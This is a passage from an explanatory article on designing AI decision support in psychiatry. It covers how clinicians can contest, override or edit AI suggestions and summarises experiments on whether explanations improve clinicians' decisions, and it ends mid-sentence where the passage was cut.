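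Clinicians can also ask for reasons they can test. For example, a psychiatrist might ask what change to the case would lead the model to recommend outpatient care instead of admission. If it answers "a relative who could stay with the patient," she can add such a relative to the case and submit it again in a new conversation. If the recommendation doesn't change, the explanation was wrong about the model, though the original recommendation may still be right for the patient.

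Whether an unfaithful explanation is still useful depends on what the clinician wants to learn from it:

| Use of the explanation | Still works if it is unfaithful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a stated fact | Yes | The record or the patient can confirm it |
| Spotting a missed guideline | Yes | The guideline applies however the model reached its answer |
| Finding another question to ask | Yes | The patient's answer shows whether it matters |
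| Ruling out an effect of ethnicity | No | The reasons can leave out an influence |
| Confirming that a fact affected the answer | No | The reasons can include facts that made no difference |
| Estimating the chance that the answer is right | No | Wrong answers can come with convincing reasons |

Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, to report whether an added detail influenced their answers. One method uses examples of correct reports, and the other rewards a model when the influences it mentions match those found by testing. A clinic would still need evidence that the training works for its own model and for psychiatric cases, where the influence may be a patient's ethnicity or a colleague's diagnosis in an old letter.

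## Controls for changing, rejecting and approving a suggestion

A psychiatrist who finds a mistake in a model's reasons needs a way to act on it. She might correct a fact and run the model again, choose a different option, or reject the suggestion and record why. If the screen has only an "accept" button, she can see the mistake but can't fix it there.

### Contestable ratings of therapists

The idea of designing for contestability comes from work on software that rates therapists. In 2017, the design researcher Tad Hirsch and his colleagues argued that explaining a rating was not enough and that therapists should also be able to challenge it. Suppose a therapist understands why the software gave her a low score for empathy but thinks the score is wrong. If she cannot object, her supervisor still sees the low score.

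The CORE-MI tool rates motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients resolve mixed feelings about a change such as giving up drinking. According to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018), the software learned from 300,000 statements from 356 recorded sessions, which experts had labelled by how closely they followed the method's techniques.

Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies*, describe how a system of this kind gets from a recording to a rating:

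1. Software finds the speech in the recording, separates the two voices, turns the speech into text and works out which speaker is the therapist.
2. It divides the transcript into short units that each express one thought.
3. A model labels each of the therapist's units, for example as an open question, a reflection of what the client said, or advice given without permission.
4. The system rates the whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and collaboration, and puts the results in a report.

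If the recording is too noisy to separate the speakers, the therapist gets an error message instead of a rating. Automation is appealing because it is fast, while a trained human rater can need two hours to label a 20-minute session.

To check the scores in the report, the therapist can read the transcript, see the label on each sentence, and play the audio. She can also attach a comment to a particular moment. In one of the paper's examples, a client doubts that he can do something, and the counsellor's reply, "Sure you can," has the label "confront." A therapist who meant it as encouragement might well object. The model uses the words in the transcript but not her tone of voice, so she could point her supervisor to the audio.

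A comment lets the supervisor read a therapist's objection, but the objection takes effect only if somebody can change the label and recalculate the score. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) argue that contestability in clinical decision support does more than transparency or explainability to keep professionals actively engaged with a system, and that it requires suitable governance as well as a suitable screen. For example, if ten therapists object to the same kind of label, the clinic needs a way to get the model corrected.

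### Who objects to a rating

In *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) tested CORE-MI with 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors. Each conducted a mock session, saw the ratings and was interviewed. All thought the tool could be useful for feedback and supervision, although some had trouble understanding what the measures meant.

Experienced counsellors were more likely to question a rating that didn't match their own view of the session. The novices seemed willing to accept the ratings because they considered them objective, and a comment box won't help a trainee who assumes that the computer is right.

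The experienced counsellors may have been wrong to object. According to Northeastern's article, counsellors rarely get feedback, so they may not know how good their work is. Researchers would need an independent human rating of the same sessions to find out whether the objections were justified. Northeastern reports that the software is about 90% accurate compared with a human expert, but doesn't say whether this refers to single statements or whole sessions.

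Four counsellors worried that employers could misuse the tool. The ratings had no consequences in the study, and a therapist whose pay or job depended on them might object more often, or might be afraid to object at all. Hirsch and several of the system's other developers co-founded Lyssn, so they have a financial interest in the approach.

Therapists in the trial *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* also liked seeing a breakdown of the skills they had used, and one felt more aware of using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). These comments suggest that therapists find the ratings interesting, but getting them to dispute a wrong rating is harder.

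### Predictions that don't suggest an action

Jacobs, He and colleagues worked with 14 primary care clinicians to design a tool for choosing antidepressants (*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, 2021). Ten clinicians discussed an early version, and eight, including four of the first ten, tried a revised one.

The early version showed two predictions. A dropout score estimated the chance of the patient stopping treatment early, and a stability score estimated the chance of her staying on the same drug for at least three months. The clinicians knew they could respond to a high dropout score by calling the patient sooner, arranging therapy alongside the drug, or increasing the dose more slowly.

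The clinicians had more trouble with the stability score. One said that a high score might make later appointments less frequent. Another worried that a patient who seemed stable might be at home with side effects and not contact the clinic. The clinicians were unsure what to do with the score even if it was right, so a better explanation wouldn't have solved this. In the revised version, Jacobs and colleagues made the dropout score more prominent and listed possible next steps beside it for patients in the highest-risk quarter.

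*Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health* (Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, 2022) found similar problems with a model that predicts whether a patient's symptoms will reliably improve by the end of online CBT. Patients on the SilverCloud platform work through the therapy by themselves, and a supporter, usually a psychology graduate, reviews their progress every week or two and sends them messages. The researchers interviewed 15 supporters about their work, then held 13 design sessions in which supporters looked at mock-ups of the prediction.

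Participants in the design sessions worried that the predictions could demoralise supporters, put pressure on their performance, and change patients' individual care. They also worried about over-reliance, especially by novices, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues saw among trainee counsellors.

A supporter who sees a prediction that a patient won't improve has nothing to accept or reject in the ordinary sense. If she disagrees, she carries on helping him. The danger is that she puts less effort into her messages without meaning to, and the prediction then comes true partly because she saw it. An override button wouldn't prevent this, but a prompt to review the patient's treatment might, because it gives her something useful to do whether or not the prediction is right.

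### One option or several

The clinicians who worked with Jacobs and colleagues wanted to see all the suitable antidepressants at once. The revised tool therefore put the drugs side by side in a table similar to one the clinicians already used. A clinician who disagreed with one recommendation could still use the rest of the table.

The doctor could also change the information behind the recommendations. If the patient complained of fatigue, the doctor could select "fatigue," and the drugs recommended for it would appear as favourable unless they conflicted with another symptom. This resembles correcting a concept score, but the doctor can also add information missing from the record, including which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. Several clinicians wanted to use the table with the patient for this reason.

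Two specialists in psychiatric drugs had written the rules behind the table, such as favouring bupropion for patients with poor concentration. A doctor could hover over a drug to see its rules and find the one that didn't suit her patient. A single rule is much easier to dispute than a score from a model with hundreds of inputs.

Clinicians can only change what the designers have included. Participants asked for the tool to include pregnancy and suicidality, which it did not yet cover. Without a switch for pregnancy, the table could mark a drug as favourable without accounting for a patient's pregnancy, and the doctor would have to notice the problem.

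### Reasons on every screen or only on request

The early version of the antidepressant tool included a feature attribution for each prediction. Clinicians mostly found it unnecessary, and one said the factors felt "a little random" and might not change what the doctor did. Appointments were short, and the clinicians wanted to decide once whether to trust the software, based on clinical trials and the experience of colleagues, rather than every time they used it.

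Jacobs and colleagues replaced the factor chart with a link to a page about how they had validated the model. The page gave clinicians the kind of evidence they had asked for, but it couldn't help them spot an error in an individual patient's record.

The clinicians' views changed when a prediction surprised them. The revised tool predicted a high dropout risk for an invented patient who seemed fairly healthy, and participants wanted to know why. One asked whether the cause would be side effects or a drug that didn't work, because the doctor would respond differently to each. The old chart could not have shown the cause, since it listed factors correlated with dropout.

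After seeing nortriptyline recommended, one participant in a study by Jacobs and colleagues reconsidered whether the patient had pain that the drug could treat. More often, participants became confused and abandoned surprising recommendations, so they could lose good advice as well as bad. Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend explanations on request that show how and why a suggestion differs from standard guidelines. For nortriptyline, a doctor could learn that most guidelines recommend trying other drugs first, but that the patient's migraines might justify it.

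Showing explanations only on request saves time, but it relies on the clinician noticing that something may be wrong. She is likely to ask about a strange suggestion and approve an ordinary one. If the tool recommends a common antidepressant because it missed an old episode of mania, the suggestion will look routine and she may never open the explanation. For errors like this, the software should automatically show a warning, such as "this recommendation assumes no history of mania."

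### Who judges first

A psychiatrist who sees the model's answer before forming her own may adopt it, and a model that sees her diagnosis may repeat it. To avoid both, she can record her diagnosis where the model can't read it, then ask for the model's answer and compare the two.

Having a clinician write down her own answer before she sees the AI's suggestion is practical for a diagnosis or a choice of drug. It makes less sense for an alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient she wasn't worried about, or for a draft reply, which she doesn't need once she has written her own. It also takes time, and primary care appointments in the United States average only about 20 minutes, according to Jacobs and colleagues.

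In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) present a dashboard for assessing depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from recorded interviews. They describe the questionnaire scores first, then the patient's voice, words and facial expressions, and finally the AI's estimate and the clinician's decision. But clinicians can move between the panels in any order, so they may see the AI's estimate before forming their own opinion. Neither Cenacchi and colleagues nor Jacobs and colleagues tested which order leads to better decisions.

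### Editing, overriding and deferring

A clinician can correct one sentence of a draft and keep the rest, as counsellors could in CAIA's text panels. Clinicians usually have fewer choices with a score. In SimClinician, they can accept the AI's estimate, override it upwards or downwards, or defer the decision. Deferral is useful in psychiatry because the clinician often needs to see the patient again before deciding.

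Overrides are less flexible. The system scores depression from 0 to 4 and PTSD from 0 to 2, then combines them into a risk score out of 100:

risk = 100 × (0.6 × depression ÷ 4 + 0.4 × PTSD ÷ 2)

In the published algorithm, an upward override raises both scores by one. Suppose the AI gives a patient a score of 2 for depression and 0 for PTSD, so his risk is 30. A psychologist thinks his depression is worse but sees no sign of PTSD. Changing only the depression score to 3 would raise the risk to 45. But the override also raises his PTSD score to 1, which brings the risk to 65.

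The psychologist was right to disagree, but the only available correction introduces a new error. Separate controls for the two scores would fix this. Tests of an override button should check that clinicians can use it to express the disagreements they actually have.

### The extra step for disagreement

SimClinician also makes overriding a suggestion harder than accepting it. Accepting takes one click, but overriding leads to an attestation, a short extra step to confirm or justify the choice. Cenacchi and colleagues report that this step raised the acceptance rate by 22.9 percentage points and describe it as a guardrail that makes decisions safer.

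The researchers simulated 480,000 decisions based on 276 real interviews, and no clinicians took part. For each decision, a program calculated the probabilities of accepting, raising or lowering the estimate, then chose one of these at random according to the probabilities. When the extra step was on, the program changed any override with a probability below a set threshold into an acceptance.

Suppose a simulated clinician has a 70% chance of accepting, a 20% chance of raising the estimate and a 10% chance of lowering it. If the threshold is 25%, both kinds of override become acceptances, and the acceptance rate goes from 70% to 100%. The program's rule produces the increase, so we can't use the result to predict how a psychologist would respond to an extra click.

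The simulation also can't show that the additional acceptances were correct, because the formula that chooses an action uses the AI's scores and the settings for that type of clinician, but not the patient's true condition. Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians are simple, and warn against mistaking gains in a simulation for clinical benefits. They propose small studies with real clinicians next.

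The paper's figure for speed has the same limitation. Ninety-five per cent of the simulated decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, which the paper presents as evidence that the extra step adds little delay, but a person could not even read the question in that time.

Requiring an extra step to override a suggestion can raise the acceptance rate without improving decisions. Suppose a clinic reviews 100 suggestions, and the extra step deters five mistaken overrides and five justified ones. Clinicians then accept ten more suggestions, but make the same number of correct decisions.

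| | Without the extra step | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 15 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 85 |
| Suggestions accepted in total | 75 | 85 |

Acceptance rises by 10 percentage points, but the number of correct decisions stays the same. The step helps only if it prevents more mistaken overrides than justified ones.

That may be true of some drug safety rules. Cenacchi and colleagues cite evidence that doctors prescribed fewer inappropriate drugs when they had to justify exceptions. The case is much weaker for a suicide-risk model whose flags are right about one time in 20, and weaker still when the clinician wants to raise an estimate that is too low. In the simulation, the extra step reduced upward overrides by two to three percentage points under two of the three clinician settings. The paper treats this as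 a way to avoid unnecessary escalation, but a psychologist would also use an upward override to correct the AI when it misses a severely depressed patient.

Asking for a reason only when clinicians accept a suggestion would push them toward rejecting it. This could be worthwhile before a serious step such as compulsory admission, but for routine suggestions it would take up time and clinicians would soon answer with stock phrases. A fairer design would ask the same short question after either choice, such as "What about this patient supports your decision?" The audit log would then include reasons for both agreement and disagreement.

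### Approving drafts with errors

Draft replies are especially easy to approve because the clinician only has to send them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them.

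According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range refers to each error separately, 25% to 35% of the doctors corrected each one. This is worrying because it suggests that a doctor's approval doesn't prove a message is safe, although the study was small and its patients were not real. The doctors might have caught more errors in messages to patients they knew.

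Clinicians might also catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts had errors. If serious errors are much rarer in practice, a clinician could approve dozens of good drafts in a row and become less careful.

Suppose a psychiatric clinic handles 40 drafts a day, and 5% of them, or two, are seriously wrong. If the clinicians catch 60% of the bad drafts, an average of 0.8 a day reach patients, or four in a five-day week. If they catch only 30%, which is closer to the rate in the simulation, 1.4 a day reach patients, or seven a week.

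Omissions can be hard to notice in a draft that reads well. In a study of replies to patients at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, AI drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. For example, a patient might write that she hasn't been able to sit still since starting a new antipsychotic, and the draft might reassure her that restlessness is common and often passes. Her psychiatrist might improve the tone and send it. But severe restlessness from these drugs can be very distressing and may increase the risk of suicide, so the reply should ask how bad it is and whether she feels safe.

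An edit box doesn't encourage the psychiatrist to look for a question missing from the draft. Before revealing the draft, the screen could show the patient's message with a prompt for her to note what she needs to find out. A clear "start again" button would also help, because rewriting a poor draft sentence by sentence can leave its basic mistake in place.

### When review saves time

A draft saves time only if:

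review time + expected editing time < writing time

The expected editing time per draft is the share of drafts that need editing multiplied by the average time it takes to edit one. Suppose a psychiatrist needs 150 seconds to write a reply herself. She takes 60 seconds to review a draft, and 40% of drafts need another 120 seconds of editing. She spends an average of 60 + 0.4 × 120 = 108 seconds on each draft, which saves her an average of 42 seconds per reply.

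In this example, the draft saves time only if she doesn't check the record. Opening it to check the patient's dose and latest blood test would bring the review to 110 seconds and the average to 158 seconds, which is longer than she would take to write the reply herself.

Studies of actual messages give mixed results on whether AI drafts save time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers concluded that editing a draft can take longer than writing from scratch. They analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and compared drafts from six AI models with real replies. They used far more messages than the simulation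 did, but comparing texts measures time less directly than watching doctors edit.

Unused drafts also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports on 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the AI's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The AI wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

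If the saving of 20 seconds per reply applied to a clinic like this, clinicians would save 400 seconds on the 20 replies they send for every 100 messages. They would lose all of that if they spent five seconds looking at each of the other 80 drafts. Producing a draft only when the clinician chooses to reply would avoid this loss.

A discarded draft also takes time to review, and writing a new reply then takes as long as it would have without the draft. If the psychiatrist used only 19.4% of her drafts and spent 30 seconds editing each of those, she would have to review every draft in less than about 23 seconds to save any time. In that time she could see whether the reply is roughly on the right subject, but she probably could not check a drug dose against the record.

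More careful review also adds to the workload. In the clinic with 40 drafts a day, the extra 50 seconds spent on the record for each draft would add up to about 33 minutes a day. If that raised the share of serious errors caught from 60% to 90%, the clinicians would catch 0.6 more errors a day, or one for about every 56 minutes of extra checking. The longer check could be well worth the time for drafts where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as messages about medication or suicidal thoughts. A quick read would usually be enough for messages about appointment times.

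## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation should improve a psychiatrist's decisions enough to justify the extra minute she spends reading it. It might help her accept more of the software's good suggestions or reject more of its bad ones. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians cases with agreed answers, along with a mix of right and wrong advice, and varying the explanations.

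A test of whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice was correct in every case, so a participant who agreed with all of it without thinking would have had a perfect score.

### Antidepressant advice that was sometimes wrong

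In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. The group had typically been prescribing for about ten years, and included 195 clinicians in psychiatry and 18 in primary care.

Each clinician read 17 short scenarios about patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. The researchers wrote five scenarios and reused them with new names and ages. Every scenario gave the length of the illness, one drug that had failed, one medical reason to avoid certain drugs, and one irrelevant medical detail.

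Five scenarios came without advice. In the other 12, the screen showed five recommended drugs with one at the top, along with predictions of whether the patient would stay on each. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves instead of using a real model, to control the errors. They made the top drug right in eight scenarios and wrong in four. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form a general opinion of one system.

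The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which named four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

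The placebo let the researchers separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of what it said.

Five other specialists, with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). A clinician's score for a scenario was the most common of the five ratings for the drug she picked. Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357. Their average scores with advice were:

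| Explanation | Top drug right | Top drug wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four combined | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. Wrong advice lowered their average to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. Right advice raised it to 0.384, but this gain was not statistically significant. Over all 12 scenarios with advice, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, because its top drug was right in two-thirds of the scenarios.

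A more accurate system would not have helped these clinicians much. On average, a right recommendation raised the score by 0.027 and a wrong one lowered it by 0.058, so it took about two right recommendations to offset one wrong one. At these rates, a system that was right 90% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.02. The clinicians mostly kept to their own choices, so they avoided some of the bad advice but also missed most of the benefit of the good advice.

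None of the explanations made a significant difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the feature-based explanation was the only one with a score significantly below the unaided level (0.262 against 0.357). Wrong advice without an explanation scored 0.298, which was not significantly different from the score with the feature-based explanation, and each clinician saw only one scenario that combined wrong advice with a feature list. Jacobs and colleagues write that explanations can make over-reliance worse, and their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The study gives stronger evidence that explanations did not solve the problem of wrong advice.

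The clinicians did not notice the harm. On a scale of 1 to 5, their confidence in their choices was 3.67 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 versus 3.52), and the type of explanation had no effect on these ratings. A hospital that surveyed its staff about the tool would have learned very little about its effect on prescribing.

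Clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning followed its recommendations less often. Those who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. Greater familiarity was also associated with slightly lower accuracy, as would be expected if clinicians ignored advice that was usually right. The most familiar clinicians were more confident and rated the recommendations as more helpful, even though they rarely followed them. However, clinicians rated their own familiarity, and its correlation with accuracy was weak (−0.188).

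The experiment has other limits. A prescriber would normally ask the patient which side effects she wants to avoid, and might suggest psychotherapy or a combination of drugs, but the scenarios allowed none of this. The researchers recruited online over two days, so the participants may not represent prescribers in general. The scores measure agreement with five specialists from the northeastern United States, not whether patients would have recovered. The unaided average of 0.357 is worse than "fair," which is surprising for people with ten years' experience. Ordinary prescribing may be poor, or the specialists' preferences may have been narrower than good practice.

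### How psychiatrists rate advice they think came from AI

Researchers in Canada studied whether psychiatrists judge advice by its quality or by who supposedly wrote it. Eighty-three psychiatrists, most still in training, took part, and 74 finished. They read notes from four appointments with an invented patient who had depression and social anxiety. Beside each note, a dashboard showed a summary of it and a treatment recommendation. Everyone saw the same summaries and recommendations, but the researchers told one group that AI had written them and the other that the patient's own psychiatrist had.

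Two of the four summaries and two of the four recommendations were wrong. One recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was clearly working. One summary left out the patient's side effects and major stresses in her life. Participants rated each item on several five-point questions:

| | Correct version | Incorrect version |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the note | 3.60 | 2.95 |
| Treatment recommendation | 3.37 | 1.80 |

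The psychiatrists noticed bad recommendations much more clearly than bad summaries. A recommendation to lower an effective dose contradicts the note, while readers can find a missing side effect only by comparing the summary with the full note. The two rows are based on different questions, so the comparison is approximate, but it fits the difficulty of noticing omissions in AI-written notes.

Psychiatrists also gave lower ratings when they thought AI was the author. Summaries averaged 3.07 in the group told that AI wrote them and 3.48 in the other group. The ratings were 3.13 and 3.61 for correct recommendations, and 1.75 and 1.86 for incorrect ones, where the difference was not significant. This suggests that psychiatrists discount good advice from AI but reject bad advice whoever wrote it. The evidence is tentative, because the direct test of whether the gap depended on the recommendation's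 quality fell short of significance (p = 0.079).

The Canadian psychiatrists were much more critical of wrong advice than the American prescribers, who barely distinguished it from correct advice. The errors in the Canadian study may have been more obvious. The Canadians were also asked to judge the advice, while the Americans had to choose a drug with the advice on the screen, and people may well find more errors when that is their task. The Canadian researchers did not vary the explanations or ask for a treatment decision, so their results can't show whether an explanation would change what psychiatrists prescribe.

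### Trust is the wrong thing to measure

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, screened 778 articles and found ten that measured whether explanations make practising clinicians trust AI more. Explanations increased trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and had mixed effects in two. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher in all ten. One study had only two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

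Larger and better studies of trust would still not show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. If an explanation shows that the software has mixed up two patients, a psychiatrist should trust that suggestion less, but on a trust questionnaire the lower score would count as a failure of the explanation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use a pair of measures that avoid this problem. Clinicians answer first without help, then see the AI's answer and give a final one. The researchers then look only at cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

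relative AI reliance = cases where the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the clinician kept her own right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

A clinician with perfect judgement about when to follow the AI would score 100% on both measures. One who always followed it would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

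Suppose a psychiatrist reviews 20 cases where only the AI's initial answer is right and 20 where only hers is. With a fluent, confident explanation, she switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the first 20 and keeps her own in 6 of the second 20. With a plainer explanation that states its weak points, she switches in 14 and keeps her own in 14. She trusts the software more with the fluent explanation, but ends up right in 22 of the 40 cases, compared with 28 with the plainer one.

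In two of the studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, explanations affected clinicians' trust and the quality of their decisions differently. In one, doctors and pharmacists making chemotherapy decisions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones. In the other, 223 doctors looked at X-rays with or without marks that showed the reason for the advice. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors without specialist training in radiology but had little effect on their trust.

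### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The closest evidence on several tools that psychiatrists are starting to use, including explanations written by a language model, comes from experiments in other specialties. Diagnoses are easier to confirm in those specialties than in psychiatry, so explanations may work better there.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a few lines of text and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three each received GPT-4 output in a different format: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

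| Output from the model | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made its diagnoses five points more accurate, so some of the benefit came from better advice rather than from the explanation. That improvement could account for much of the 7.2-point gap between the step-by-step group and the short-answer group.

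Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still did better. But when they kept only the cases where the AI model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. They point out that the second method excludes the cases where support made the most difference.

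When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed the model 30.4% of the time and those in the short-answer group 30.6%, so longer explanations did not visibly help them reject errors. The group shown five possible diagnoses followed the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time. A list of five can look complete, so doctors may stop considering other diagnoses.

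This matters for treatment rankings in psychiatry because a ranking of five drugs could discourage a doctor from considering one that isn't on it. The primary care clinicians who helped design the antidepressant tool wanted to see all suitable drugs together. The comparison with scans is loose, since several antidepressants can be reasonable for one patient, while a scan usually has one right diagnosis.

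GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. As in the antidepressant experiment, people who received advice did worse than its source. Radiologists would normally have the patient's history, earlier scans and colleagues to consult, so this result doesn't mean a hospital should remove them.

### Doctors and lay people judging skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how people with and without medical training judged 12 photographs of skin with help from an AI model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw highlighted areas of the photograph, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it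 help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

The 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs.

| Change in lay participants' accuracy | Prediction only | Written explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
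| Overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation gave the best overall result, but it didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It made them follow the AI more in both cases, which raised the average because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same but the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, the written explanation would no longer be better than the prediction alone. A test with a very accurate model can therefore make an explanation look useful when it is only persuasive.

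The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of typing in the diagnosis. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction only and 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors resist bad advice. Part of the reason may be that a group that is right about one time in nine has little accuracy to lose. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing her score. The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task, and the students depended on the AI more than the doctors did, which does suggest that training helps.

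One clear benefit of written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist, even if the explanations haven't improved the diagnoses.

The study also bears on whether clinicians should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Half the conditions showed the advice before the participant answered, and half showed it afterwards. Accuracy was about the same in both orders once everyone had seen the same information. But among doctors who received written explanations, seeing the AI first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research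 in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis. For now, the case for judging first rests more on keeping the clinician's opinion independent than on proof that it improves decisions.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied links to published sources, which are similar to links from a draft note to a transcript. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with citations. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer.

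With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. From the published counts, CORA's own accuracy in these cases works out to 87.5%, so the doctors again did better with help than without it, but worse than the system alone.

The two reliance measures were nearly equal. Doctors adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they needed it, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. The balance disappears when the cases are separated by whether the doctor thought a source supported CORA's answer:

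| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors reasonably used the sources as evidence. Checking the sources helped them correct their mistakes, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a right answer of their own in 15 of 23 cases.

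The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to see a supportive source. Each doctor judged the support herself just before her final answer, and a doctor whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support. Every doctor saw citations, so nobody knows how well the group would have done with CORA's answers alone.

The same thing could easily happen in psychiatry. Suppose software recommends an antidepressant for a depressed patient and cites a guideline that lists it as a first choice. The psychiatrist takes ten seconds to confirm that the citation is accurate. But the guideline passage covers only patients with no history of mania, and this patient had a manic episode in her twenties. The psychiatrist needed to check whether the guideline applies to her patient, but she checked only that it says what the software claims.

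### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

To explain the mixed results, the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose software claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. Checking this by hand takes several minutes, but with the explanation "83 × 97," anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. An explanation such as "the number resembles others that are not prime" would tell the reader more about the software but would not help them check the claim.

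Many explanations in medicine show what affected a prediction but leave the doctor to interpret the evidence. Highlighted areas on a scan are one example. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlights brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

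A logic problem is closer to the first kind, because everything needed to check the answer is on the page. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

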